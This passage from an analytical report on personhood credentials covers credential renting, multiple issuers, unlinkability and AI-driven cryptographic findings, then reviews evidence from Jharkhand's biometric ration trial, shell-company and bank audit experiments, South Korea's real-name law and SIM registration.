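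Relationship credentials don't overturn Douceur's result, because they still depend on authorities. A group of cheats can vouch for each other, so uniqueness has to come from the authority, and the mathematics can't guarantee the quality of the authority's check. Relationship credentials instead help people judge whether a unique person is trustworthy. A new credential with no relationships behind it could belong to an honest newcomer or to somebody who enrolled yesterday to rent it out, so honest newcomers will face suspicion too.

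### Proof of enrolment, not presence

The forum learns that somebody enrolled and that this person's secret produced the tag, but not who is holding the phone or whether anybody is. Alice can lend the phone to a stranger, send him a copy of her secret, or sign up herself and sell him the account. The proof is valid in every case because the statement it proves is true, so no improvement in the mathematics will prevent this.

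Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential open unlimited accounts. People would prove their personhood and hand the accounts to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for them at a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues propose limiting the number of accounts per credential. Without a limit, an attacker who wants 1,000 accounts needs only one willing helper. A limit of one account per credential raises that to 1,000 helpers, and a limit of three raises it to 334. Adler and colleagues add that people would be reluctant to sell their only credential, which should push up the price.

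The first half of that argument is solid, but the second is weaker than it looks because of how tags work. Somebody who never visits the forum gives up nothing by renting out their place there. If the forum bans the account, the ban applies only to that person's forum tag, so they can still use the shop, their dating site and everything else. The unlinkability that protects Alice's privacy also protects her from the consequences of renting. So the price of a rented account only has to cover a little effort and the loss of a place the person wasn't using, rather than what their whole online life is worth to them.

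Cryptographers have proposed ways to make credentials harder to transfer. A credential can be tied to something valuable, so that anyone who lends the secret also lends access to, for example, their bank account. The secret can also be locked inside the phone's hardware. Both discourage people from handing over the secret, but a holder can keep it and produce proofs for someone else on request. *BioBind* (2026) links the biometric check for duplicates to later logins. That would stop a stranger from using the holder's phone without them, but the holder could still look into the camera and then pass the session to the stranger.

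Short expiry forces an attacker who rents credentials to keep paying for them. If credentials last a week, he must pay his helpers 52 times a year, but honest users must also renew theirs every week. Even regular checks don't rule out renting. In Idena, a personhood system that launched in 2019, "puppeteers" paid people to hand over their secret keys and keep proving that they were unique, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024).

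### More issuers, more accounts

Each issuer keeps its own list, so someone who enrols with three issuers has three secrets and three unrelated tags at the forum. Adler and colleagues accept this, noting that a person with three credentials is a much smaller problem than one with a hundred, which seems right for spam and fake reviews.

Letting one person hold credentials from several issuers is a serious flaw in any system that counts people. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford argues that proof of personhood must put participants on an equal footing, with "one person, one vote." If an online vote accepts three issuers, people who enrol with all of them get three votes, while people whom only one issuer will serve get one. Several issuers also make it easier to collect accounts by renting credentials. With three issuers and three accounts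 per credential, a renter needs only 112 people to get 1,000 accounts.

Adler and colleagues suggest two remedies. A service can accept only issuers whose members barely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Alternatively, issuers that rely on the same ID card can privately check with each other whether someone has already used it. The second remedy partly rebuilds the single register that Adler and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it doesn't work when issuers rely on different evidence, such as a passport and an iris scan.

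### Nobody to trace

Unlinkability is a deliberate choice, but it makes people harder to hold accountable. A fraudster banned from one dating site can join another with the same credential, because neither site can tell that it is the same person. The police can't find out from the issuer who is behind an account, because the issuer doesn't know. For the same reason, as Adler and colleagues note, the victim of an AI agent can't learn whom to sue from a credential alone.

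With personhood credentials, a ban from a single service becomes much harsher than it is today. It applies to the person rather than an email address, so someone banned by mistake can't open a new account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask services to make their rules easy to find.

Anonymity can also hide cheating by the issuer. A dishonest issuer could add commitments that belong to nobody and use them to pose as people who don't exist. No service could tell these from real members, because the proof makes all members look alike. Outsiders could compare the length of the list with the population, and would notice if a country of five million adults had seven million credentials, but they wouldn't notice an extra ten thousand. Auditors therefore have to check that the issuer keeps to the credential limit, because the zero-knowledge proof doesn't enforce it.

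### What AI has done to cryptography

In 2024, Adler and colleagues wrote that cryptography relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knew, neither people nor AI systems could solve efficiently. AI has since produced two findings that bear on this claim.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards, and that reviewers of the work consider current data safe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to the new standards, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). Since the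 attack also needs a powerful quantum computer, it is no immediate danger to personhood credentials.

The more important finding became public on December 2, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but the new post-quantum standards don't share them. Neither company is publishing its methods.

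So outsiders have to guess which algorithms are weak. In the best-known guess, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. An elliptic-curve system does the same kind of calculation as the toy tags above, with points on a curve in place of remainders, and it is secure only if nobody can reverse that calculation. Valsorda's main evidence is a list of methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for in their systems. The list includes the popular 256-bit curves and pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves, mostly of about the same size. It omits two larger curves and RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

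The security specialist Ryan Hurst is less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that earlier NSA guidance already preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys, so the agency might have written the same list with no new attack in mind. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare is gloomier and says people should assume RSA is affected too. Valsorda's reading is plausible, but no official has confirmed it. The NSA's list also includes methods that engineers gave up years ago for other reasons, so being on it is weak evidence of a new attack.

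This matters for personhood credentials because many designs use these curves. The table sorts some common building blocks by the mathematics they depend on. It includes U-Prove and Idemix, two older anonymous-credential systems that Adler and colleagues cite as practical examples.

| Building block | What its security depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SyRA | Pairings on elliptic curves | On the NSA's list |
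| Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs (zk-SNARKs) | Pairings, often on curves of about 255 bits | On the NSA's list |
| Digital IDs signed with the common P-256 curve | 256-bit elliptic curve | Weak if Valsorda is right |
| U-Prove | Discrete logarithms, in some versions on 256-bit curves | Those versions are weak if Valsorda is right |
| Idemix, original version | RSA | Not on the list, but opinions differ |
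| Hash-based tags, Merkle trees and zk-STARK proofs | Hash functions | No reported weakness |

An attacker who could derive an issuer's signing key from its public key could issue any number of fake credentials. An attacker who could break a pairing-based proof system could prove membership without a credential. Either way, the fakes would be indistinguishable from real members, and the issuer would probably have to cancel everyone's credential and start again with different cryptography.

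Privacy could suffer too, and switching algorithms later wouldn't undo the damage. If a service has stored tags that depend on discrete logarithms, like those in the toy example, anyone who later learns to compute those logarithms can recover the secrets and link years of old accounts. Hash-based tags avoid this. Designers who start now can also use hash-based proofs, which are larger but don't need elliptic curves, and have the issuer sign with a post-quantum standard.

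Adler and colleagues' premise holds only in a narrower form. AI can break some cryptography that experts trusted, though it hasn't broken the post-quantum standards or the main hash functions. An issuer needs to be able to replace its algorithms quickly, which is harder when millions of people hold credentials on their own phones.

How urgent this is depends on the attacker. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thinks it will remain a matter of national security. A government that wanted to flood another country's public consultation might find it useful, but a spammer who needs a thousand accounts will find it much easier to rent them.

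## Randomised trials and audit experiments on identity checks

Even with good cryptography, a personhood credential depends on an initial check of each person and on what happens to those who fail it. The best evidence on both comes from experiments on existing identity checks. Some are randomised trials, in which a government introduces a check first in places chosen at random, so that later differences between those places and the rest are effects of the check. Others are audits, in which researchers approach firms as customers to see whether they do the checks the law requires.

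### Fingerprints for rice

The largest trial took place in the Indian state of Jharkhand. India sells rice and wheat to poor households through local ration shops, at 10 to 20% of the market price. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg a month for each member. Shop dealers can profit by diverting the grain to the open market. By one estimate, 44% of Jharkhand's ration grain went missing in 2011–12.

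In August 2016 the state began putting fingerprint readers in the shops. Before that, people showed a paper card, and neighbours or friends sometimes collected rations for each other. The new system required somebody in the household to get a number in Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, link it to the ration card and scan a finger at every purchase. After three failed scans, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message. Households with no linked number had no effective fallback.

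For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomise the order of the rollout. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got the readers early and the other 45 got them later. The sample represents 15.1 million people. They interviewed about 3,800 households several times and compared the answers with official records of what the government had sent to the shops. They call the difference leakage. Few studies of Aadhaar combine official records, which show money saved, with household interviews, which show hardship.

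In the areas still waiting for the fingerprint check, the government sent goods worth Rs 579 per ration card each month and households received Rs 463 (about $7 at the time), so a fifth of the value leaked. The check changed neither figure much. Leakage rose by Rs 14, which could be due to chance. This is unsurprising because the government kept sending every shop its full allocation, whatever the fingerprint readers recorded.

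The check also targeted a rare problem. Fingerprint readers are good at exposing "ghosts", households that exist only on paper. The survey team looked for every sampled household and confirmed that 1.5% were ghosts, with another 1.5% uncertain. About 15% of households received nothing in a given month, but nearly all of them were real families who wanted their grain.

The change raised honest customers' cost of collecting rations, counting fares and lost time, by 17%, from Rs 41 a month to about Rs 48, and doubled the number of wasted trips. The share of households that received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this amounts to nearly 300,000 people across the areas that had the readers and that their sample represents.

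The 2.4-point effect is only weakly significant on its own. It is much clearer among the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card when the trial began. Their chance of getting nothing rose by ten points, and they were poorer and less educated than other households. The researchers found no worse effects where the mobile signal was weak, though many people had worried that poor reception would be the main obstacle in remote villages.

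### When the records began to count

In July 2017 Jharkhand started using the readers' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop's records showed grain left over, the government sent it that much less. Muralidharan and colleagues call this reconciliation.

Suppose a shop needs 100 kg a month to serve everyone on its list but hands out 85 kg. Under the old rules, the government sent another 100 kg each month regardless. After eight months the records show 120 kg in stock, more than a month's supply, so under the new rules the government sends nothing. The shop can still serve everyone if the dealer has the 120 kg, but if the dealer sold it months ago, there is nothing for customers.

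Many customers seem to have experienced something like this, and it was worse where the readers had been running longer, because more grain had accumulated in the records. The table compares the two groups of shops, with rupee figures per ration card for rice and wheat in the first month.

| | Early areas (11 months of records) | Late areas (2 months of records) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock the shop should have had | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
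| Fall in the value the government sent | Rs 182 | Rs 92 |
| Fall in the value households received | Rs 62 | Rs 20 |
| Rise in share of households receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Leakage fell by Rs 121 in the early areas and Rs 72 in the late ones, but 1.2 to 1.7 million more people went without rations in that first month. Dealers and customers both hated the policy, and the state suspended it after four months, then brought it back the following year. Across the two stages, 1.5 to 2 million people lost their rations at some point. The journal version, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), reports the same total.

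The fingerprint records were also partly false. Households told interviewers that they had received less grain than they had signed for. They had a reason to sign, since a shop that reported handing out less would get less the next month. The fingerprint reader correctly identified the person collecting the grain but could not verify how much they received.

### Was it the check or the rush?

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a better-managed transition would have avoided most of the harm. The first stage mainly hurt households without a linked number, and a manual override or more time would have protected them. In the second stage, the state could have started every dealer's records afresh instead of holding dealers responsible for months of grain that might already have been sold or spoilt.

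The researchers' evidence for the clean slate comes from the lottery, which randomly determined which shops had long records and therefore, on average, which had large balances on paper. Between the late and early areas, the average balance rises by 4,369 kg and the loss to households grows by Rs 42. Extending a straight line through those two points to a balance of zero gives a gain of about Rs 12 instead of a loss. The researchers' own calculation, which uses each shop's balance per ration card, gives a gain of Rs 7, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. They estimate that leakage would still have fallen by 77%.

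The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi dispute this. Drèze told the Indian news site The Wire that claiming a success against corruption was like "shooting at the tyres of a car" and counting the lighter traffic as a bonus. He and Khera had studied the same system earlier with other co-authors and called the result "pain without gain". Both sides agree about the first stage, where the trial confirmed that earlier finding. They disagree about reconciliation, which Jharkhand introduced everywhere at once, so that part of the study has no randomised control group. The critics also point out that the policy collapsed within months, and they doubt the method behind the clean-slate estimate.

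In a reply, Muralidharan and his co-authors concede that their popular articles should have said which results came from the randomised trial. In defence of the reconciliation results, they point out that deliveries of rice and wheat dropped abruptly in July 2017, while deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, did not. The drop was larger in the early areas, and that difference is a randomised result. Dealers in those areas had also come to expect bribes for a shop licence to be 72% lower, which suggests that they expected to steal less, though only about a third of dealers answered that question.

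The researchers are convincing on whether leakage fell, since nobody has offered another reason for such a sudden drop in just those goods. The clean-slate estimate is weaker. Extrapolating to zero is plausible, because 15% of shops started with almost nothing on their books, but no state official tried the policy, and dealers who lose income every month may find a new way to recover it after the study ends. The critics are also right that a policy's unpopularity is part of its effect. The researchers prefer to quote the first month, when households bore a third of the cut in early areas, but over all four months they bore about half.

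Neither stage of the trial covers the ration cards that Jharkhand cancelled. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state removed about 6% of cards in the study districts, three times the rate of the previous two years. The Wire reported that 26 of the 213 cancelled cards in the researchers' sample belonged to ghost households, so about 88% belonged to real ones. The state cancelled 36% of the cards with no linked Aadhaar number and 2% of those with one.

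By May 2018 more than 99% of cards had a linked Aadhaar number, but part of that rise must have come from deleting cards without one. In October 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after the state had cancelled her family's card for lack of an Aadhaar link. Activists and neighbours blamed hunger, while the government blamed malaria.

### A slower rollout in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had already run a trial of biometric payments in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, with much better results. It covered 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people (Banerjee, 2026, *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*). The state gave people smartcards for collecting pensions and wages from a public works programme, which reduced leakage and payment delays. The cards ran on the state's own database, and the smartcard programme began in 2006, three years before Aadhaar.

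Andhra Pradesh let officials pay people by hand if the card failed or they didn't have one. Two years after the rollout, fewer than half of payments used the biometric check. In Jharkhand, over 90% of households reported that their shop used the readers after six months. The money saved in Andhra Pradesh went to the recipients. Of those surveyed there, 93% liked the reform, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

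Muralidharan and colleagues mostly attribute the different results in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand to overrides and patience. They add that Jharkhand's government wanted to save money, whereas Andhra Pradesh's wanted to improve the service. But nobody randomised which state got which policy, and other differences between the states could also explain the results. Andhra Pradesh's programme paid cash, while Jharkhand's sold grain. In Andhra Pradesh, much of the leakage went to ghost beneficiaries and to households that had done no work, which a biometric check should catch, while Jharkhand had few ghosts. Jharkhand also ranked 17th of 19 large states for quality of government.

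Muralidharan and colleagues cite a survey by Aadil, Gelb and colleagues (2019) in Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district, where people bought rations with Aadhaar checks much like Jharkhand's. The survey found few reports of people losing rations because of the check, which its researchers credited to the several fallback methods available. This makes it hard to blame the fingerprint reader itself for the ration losses in Jharkhand.

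Overrides are riskier, however, for an issuer of personhood credentials than for a ration shop. In a ration shop, an override at worst lets through one more bag of rice. If an issuer lets staff enrol people by hand, anyone who can bribe the staff can get as many credentials as they can pay for. Andhra Pradesh could accept a loose check because it was already better than what came before.

Both trials are about things people badly need. A family that depends on cheap rice will make a second trip to the shop, as many did in Jharkhand, but someone who wants to comment on a news story may not try twice. We therefore can't estimate from these trials how many people would stop speaking online if websites asked for proof that they were human, and the share could be far higher than 2.4%.

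### Shopping for an untraceable company

The Indian trials measure how a check affects the people who face it, while audits of KYC rules measure whether anyone carries out the check. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman first audited firms that set up shell companies, which are companies with no real business of their own. A shell company can own property and hold a bank account, so investigators who trace stolen money to one can't identify the person behind it unless somebody recorded who that is. FATF's rules require countries to make sure that somebody records this information.

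For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and, starting around 2010, sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 incorporation agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked what identity documents the agent would need. The researchers varied the rest of the email at random. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third group came from places that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Some of the consultants from low-corruption countries mentioned the FATF rule or its penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

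The table gives the results for the main international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Email | Replied | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted some ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk consultant | 55 | 11 | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Low-risk, mentions the FATF rule | 51 | 9 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| Low-risk, mentions penalties | 50 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 8 |
| Low-risk, offers extra money | 50 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
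| Corruption risk | 46 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Terrorism risk | 42 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 5 |

Only the replies in the fourth column meet the international standard, which the researchers took to be a certified copy of a photo ID. Including the American agents, 48% of all replies did not meet it, and in 22% the agent asked for no documents. One agent told a supposed terrorist financier that he could have his company anonymously "for an extra $25".

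The risky customers got fewer replies, and because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the customer's profile must have caused the difference. Some agents were evidently screening by keeping quiet. (Most silence meant nothing, though. When the researchers sent the silent agents a harmless question about whether they were still in business, 91% ignored that as well.)

Among the agents who replied, the customer's profile made little difference to whether they asked for certified ID. About 34% of those who answered the low-risk consultant did so, compared with 33% for the corruption risk and 37% for the terrorism risk. Under FATF's "risk-based approach", by contrast, riskier customers should face harder questions.

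Findley and colleagues convert the last column into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer has to approach to be offered a company without requiring ID. If 8.7% of emails produce such an offer, the count is 100 divided by 8.7, or about 11.5. The count for the customer profiled as a terrorism risk was higher, at 18.5, but he could still email that many agents in an evening.

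On average, a buyer had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries before one offered an untraceable company, although the governments of rich countries had done most to write the rules. American incorporation services were among the easiest in the world to buy from. In the separate American sample, only ten replies asked for certified documents, and 41.5% of the agents who replied asked for no identity documents. Mentioning to American agents that the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, enforces disclosure cut no-ID offers from 11% of emails to under 8%. Outside America, mentioning Financial Action Task Force (FATF) penalties had no clear effect on such offers. Agents seem to worry more about an agency that might visit them.

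A survey could not have produced these figures, since few agents would admit to breaking the rules. But the invented customers were blunt and clumsy, with spelling mistakes and free email accounts, and some agents took them for scammers. A real money launderer can send a lawyer, or a friend with a clean passport. So the experiment measures how firms treat an obvious risk. It doesn't show what criminals do after a firm refuses them.

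### Shopping for a bank account

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, so the same researchers next approached banks. This time they used real companies, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They chose where to register the companies to signal different risks: Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea for corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for tax havens, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. Their Pakistani company had still not been registered after two years, so they used a Pakistani trust for much of that part of the experiment. Companies in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison.

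*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early version of the study, reports 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks, including the headquarters of every bank on the international wire-transfer network. The approaches received 3,532 replies, or 22.7%. The table shows how each kind of risk changed the banks' behaviour compared with an ordinary request.

| What the email signalled | Replies | Refusals | Offers of an account |
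|---|---|---|---|
| Owner insists on secrecy | Slightly fewer | More | Fewer, both with and without an ID check |
| Terrorist financing | Fewer | More | Fewer, both with and without an ID check |
| Tax haven | Fewer | No clear change | Fewer that required the owner's ID |
| Corruption | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rules or penalties mentioned | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

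Most of these effects were small. When the researchers asked 116 specialists in international political economy to predict the results, the specialists expected many more and much larger differences. Banks also treated a company with a turnover of $30 million much like one with $500,000, so greed doesn't explain why they overlooked the risks.

Findley and colleagues think the explanation is routine. Banks write manuals and checklists so that thousands of employees will handle new customers in the same way, but the risk-based approach asks those employees to judge each customer individually. In *Banking bad?*, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call these routines "organizational scripts". *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes FATF's then president, Marcus Pleyer, who complained in 2021 that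 most firms take "a basic tick-box approach". They fill in the forms correctly but pay little attention to the risks the forms are meant to reveal.

Tick-box checks aren't always bad. A bank that demands a passport from every customer ignores differences in risk, but it does look at the passport. A personhood credential is a tick-box check by design, since the issuer wants to know the same two things about everybody. The greater worry is that a check may ask for the wrong thing. According to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, about a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that they must belong to the company's real owner. The assistant who wrote the email could have sent her own passport, a genuine document from a real, unique, identified person,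 and the account would still have been anonymous. People who rent out their credentials exploit the same gap.

The bank experiment also tests only the first half of KYC, the checks made when a customer asks to open an account. Emails can't show whether a bank that is careless at that stage would later notice an unexplained $2 million deposit. They also can't show what a compliance department would do when the actual paperwork arrived, so some banks may be stricter than their first replies suggest.

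### Ten years later

Governments tightened their rules on company ownership after the first shell-company experiment, and the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with over 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compare the results of the two rounds, again as shares of all emails.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
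| Wanted certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted some ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

Agents refused more often, but they also asked for certified ID less often and offered slightly more companies with no check. The researchers warn against reading much into small changes, because firms had entered and left the business and the second search for agents was more thorough. The decline in checking may not be real, but it would be harder to argue that ten years of new rules had produced much improvement.

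The same paper compares the first round with an index of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010. Agents in places with stricter laws behaved better on the whole, but the index accounts for only about 17% of the variation. The United States is the largest outlier among the major centres, because its agents fell far short of the law on paper.

Britain and other countries set up public registers in which companies must name their real owners. Findley, Gullo and colleagues speculate that this popular reform may have done little because it left out verification. Britain accepted the names without checking them, and its register included a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was "Heaven".

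## Before-and-after studies of identity and age-check laws

Jharkhand introduced its fingerprint readers by lottery, but most identity laws take effect on a single day everywhere they apply. Researchers then have to compare behaviour before and after that day, or places with and without the law. The better studies do both. If the share of abusive comments falls by 2 percentage points on forums under a new law and by 1.5 points on forums outside it, the law probably accounts for only half a point of the fall.

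This subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That may not be true if an election begins in the same month as the law, or if the websites that choose to comply already had ruder users. People can also move from a place with the law to one without it, which makes the law look more effective than it is, because the comparison group gains the people the other group loses.

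### South Korea makes commenters traceable

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea tested whether people behave better online when the authorities can identify them. Several incidents had built support for identification. In one, a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted photographs of her, and strangers identified her within days. People had also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides, as Lee (2012) recounts in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

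From July 2007, South Korea required portals with at least 300,000 visitors a day and news sites with at least 200,000 to verify users' identities before letting them post. People could still post under a nickname, as long as the website could link it to a person. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea, websites mostly relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked a user's name against details such as the resident registration number, the national identity number. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors a day for every kind of website, and the number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153.

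For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) collected posts from two discussion forums. People used nicknames on a leading portal's politics forum. On a leading newspaper's forum, they already used their real names before the law took effect. Cho and Kim counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and in the same period of 2006, when there was no law.

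| Share of posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (law begins in between) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (law begins in between) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing rose by 0.73 points in 2006 and fell by 1.45 points in 2007. Subtracting the first change from the second gives an estimated drop of about 2.2 points, which Cho and Kim reasonably read as a modest success for the law. But the same subtraction gives an increase of nearly 1.8 points on the newspaper forum, where commenters already used their own names and had no new reason to change. If the news alone can shift swearing that much, the 2.2-point drop is weaker evidence that the law worked than it seems.

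The Taliban had just kidnapped 23 South Koreans in Afghanistan. In *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*, the reporter Kim Tae-gyu (2007) described portals filling up with posts such as "Execute the hostages!", even though the two leading portals, Naver and Daum, had been trying out the rule since July 1. Cho and Kim don't name the portal they studied. If it was Naver or Daum, the rule already covered more than 40% of their "before" period, so they would have underestimated its effect. A call to execute hostages also wouldn't count as swearing unless it contained a word on the list.

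Cho and Kim also tracked people who had sworn before the law. They report that one-time posters became less likely to swear again and heavy posters more likely. This pattern is probably an artefact of their model, which compares each type of user in 2007 with all 2006 users combined. The comparison mostly reflects that people who post a lot have more chances to swear.

Poynter (2012) relays a report that a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the government regulator, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% under South Korea's real-name system. A law review article, *Identifying the Problem* (2009), had already described the system as relatively ineffective against online libel.

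A later comparison found more abuse, not less, on sites that verified identities. The regulator announced in December 2011 that it would drop the law, and some websites stopped checking before it formally ended. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. On the five sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

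Cho and Kwon's study doesn't show that identity checks make people ruder, which would be a surprising effect. The sites chose whether to keep checking, and those that did had different commenters. People who wrote at least ten comments accounted for nearly half of the comments on those sites and about a fifth on the others. Cho and Kwon treat the sites' choices as random, which is hard to accept with only five sites in one group. The gap in rudeness remained after they matched commenters by how much they wrote, but that matching can't remove other differences between the readers of two newspapers.

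Cho and Kwon also found that 10.7% of comments by people who logged in with a social media account were abusive, compared with 17% of those by everyone else. A linked Facebook profile shows other readers who is commenting, whereas identity verification shows only the website operator. Polite people may be more willing to link their profiles, but it's plausible that embarrassment in front of friends deters abuse more than a remote chance of prosecution.

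### Did people stop talking?

The effect on the amount of posting is even less clear. On Cho and Kim's nickname forum, monthly posts fell by about 10% in the first 60 days, from 20,083 to 18,132, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Posts more than doubled over six months, but this was a politics forum and South Korea elected a president in December 2007. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, a 2010 study from Seoul National University, found that posts, comments and participants all fell after the law and that people deleted more of what they had written. Cho and Kim object that the study covered only ten days on each side of the law.

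Most likely, some people posted less at first and the election then hid any lasting effect. The total number of posts was growing for other reasons, so it would not show whether some people never came back. Counting posts also misses what worried the law's critics most, that people might keep posting but avoid criticising the government.

### Thirty-five million records

In July 2011, hackers broke into the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. AP's *SKorea* (2011) put the number of victims at about 35 million, in a country of roughly 50 million people. But according to The Korea Times, 35 million was the two sites' combined number of users (33 million on Nate and 25 million on Cyworld, minus overlaps), and the company didn't yet know how many of them the hackers had reached. The stolen data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, and encrypted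 copies of passwords and resident registration numbers.

*South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, argues that the real-name law made the breach worse, which is only partly right. Cho and Kim note that most large South Korean websites asked for identity details at sign-up before the law, so Nate and Cyworld would probably have held many of these numbers anyway. The regulator also treated social networks and personal homepages as private spaces outside the law, which may have exempted much of Cyworld. But the law did turn a bad commercial habit into a legal duty. Websites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, or indefinitely if the post was never deleted.

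A year later, on August 23, 2012, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court struck the law down. Three people who had been unable to reply anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites had brought the case, along with Media Today, an online news publisher.

The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that making people traceable was a suitable way to pursue it, but they objected that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. Police could already trace most offenders through IP addresses, and websites could already take posts down. Police might fail to trace somebody who used another person's computer, but the identity check would fail equally against somebody who used another person's name and number.

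The judges then weighed the law's benefits against its harms. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in insulting or defamatory posts, and South Koreans could escape the rule by moving to foreign websites or social networks. As for the harms, the judges wrote that the law "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers" (unofficial translation). Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not post at all, and stored identity data could leak or reach the police for unrelated purposes.

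Some identity checks survived the ruling. In 2021 the court struck down a similar rule for news sites during election campaigns, according to Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But it later upheld checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. It also upheld compulsory identity checks for mobile phone contracts, according to the legal database CYRILLA. Large South Korean portals kept verifying their users by phone, according to ETNews. A nickname could therefore still be traced to a name through the user's phone number.

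Naver later made each commenter's past comments visible to everyone. Asia Economy's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* relies on Naver's own figures, and the drop may have had other causes, because Naver introduced a stricter AI filter and identity verification at around the same time. Lee and Bang (2021) compared Naver's comments with Daum's in *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* and found that the change made comments longer but no better.

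### Registering phone numbers

The South Korean workaround depends on phone companies knowing who their customers are. Many countries now require this even for prepaid SIM cards. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, counted at least 147, according to Statewatch's *UK*, an article on British calls for such a rule. Governments mostly hope that registration will deter crime and help the police.

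The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, wrote in 2013 and again in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that there was no evidence that compulsory SIM registration reduces crime. Operators have a reason to be sceptical because they have to run the registration, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that registration has no effect. Crime statistics are a poor way to settle the matter. Governments are likely to introduce registration when crime is already rising, so crime may keep rising even if registration helps a little. Crime may also fall because of other things the police were doing at the same time.

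The UK, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand all considered compulsory registration and decided against it. None had published its full assessment by 2013, but according to the GSMA, a key reason was the lack of evidence that registration would help criminal investigations much.

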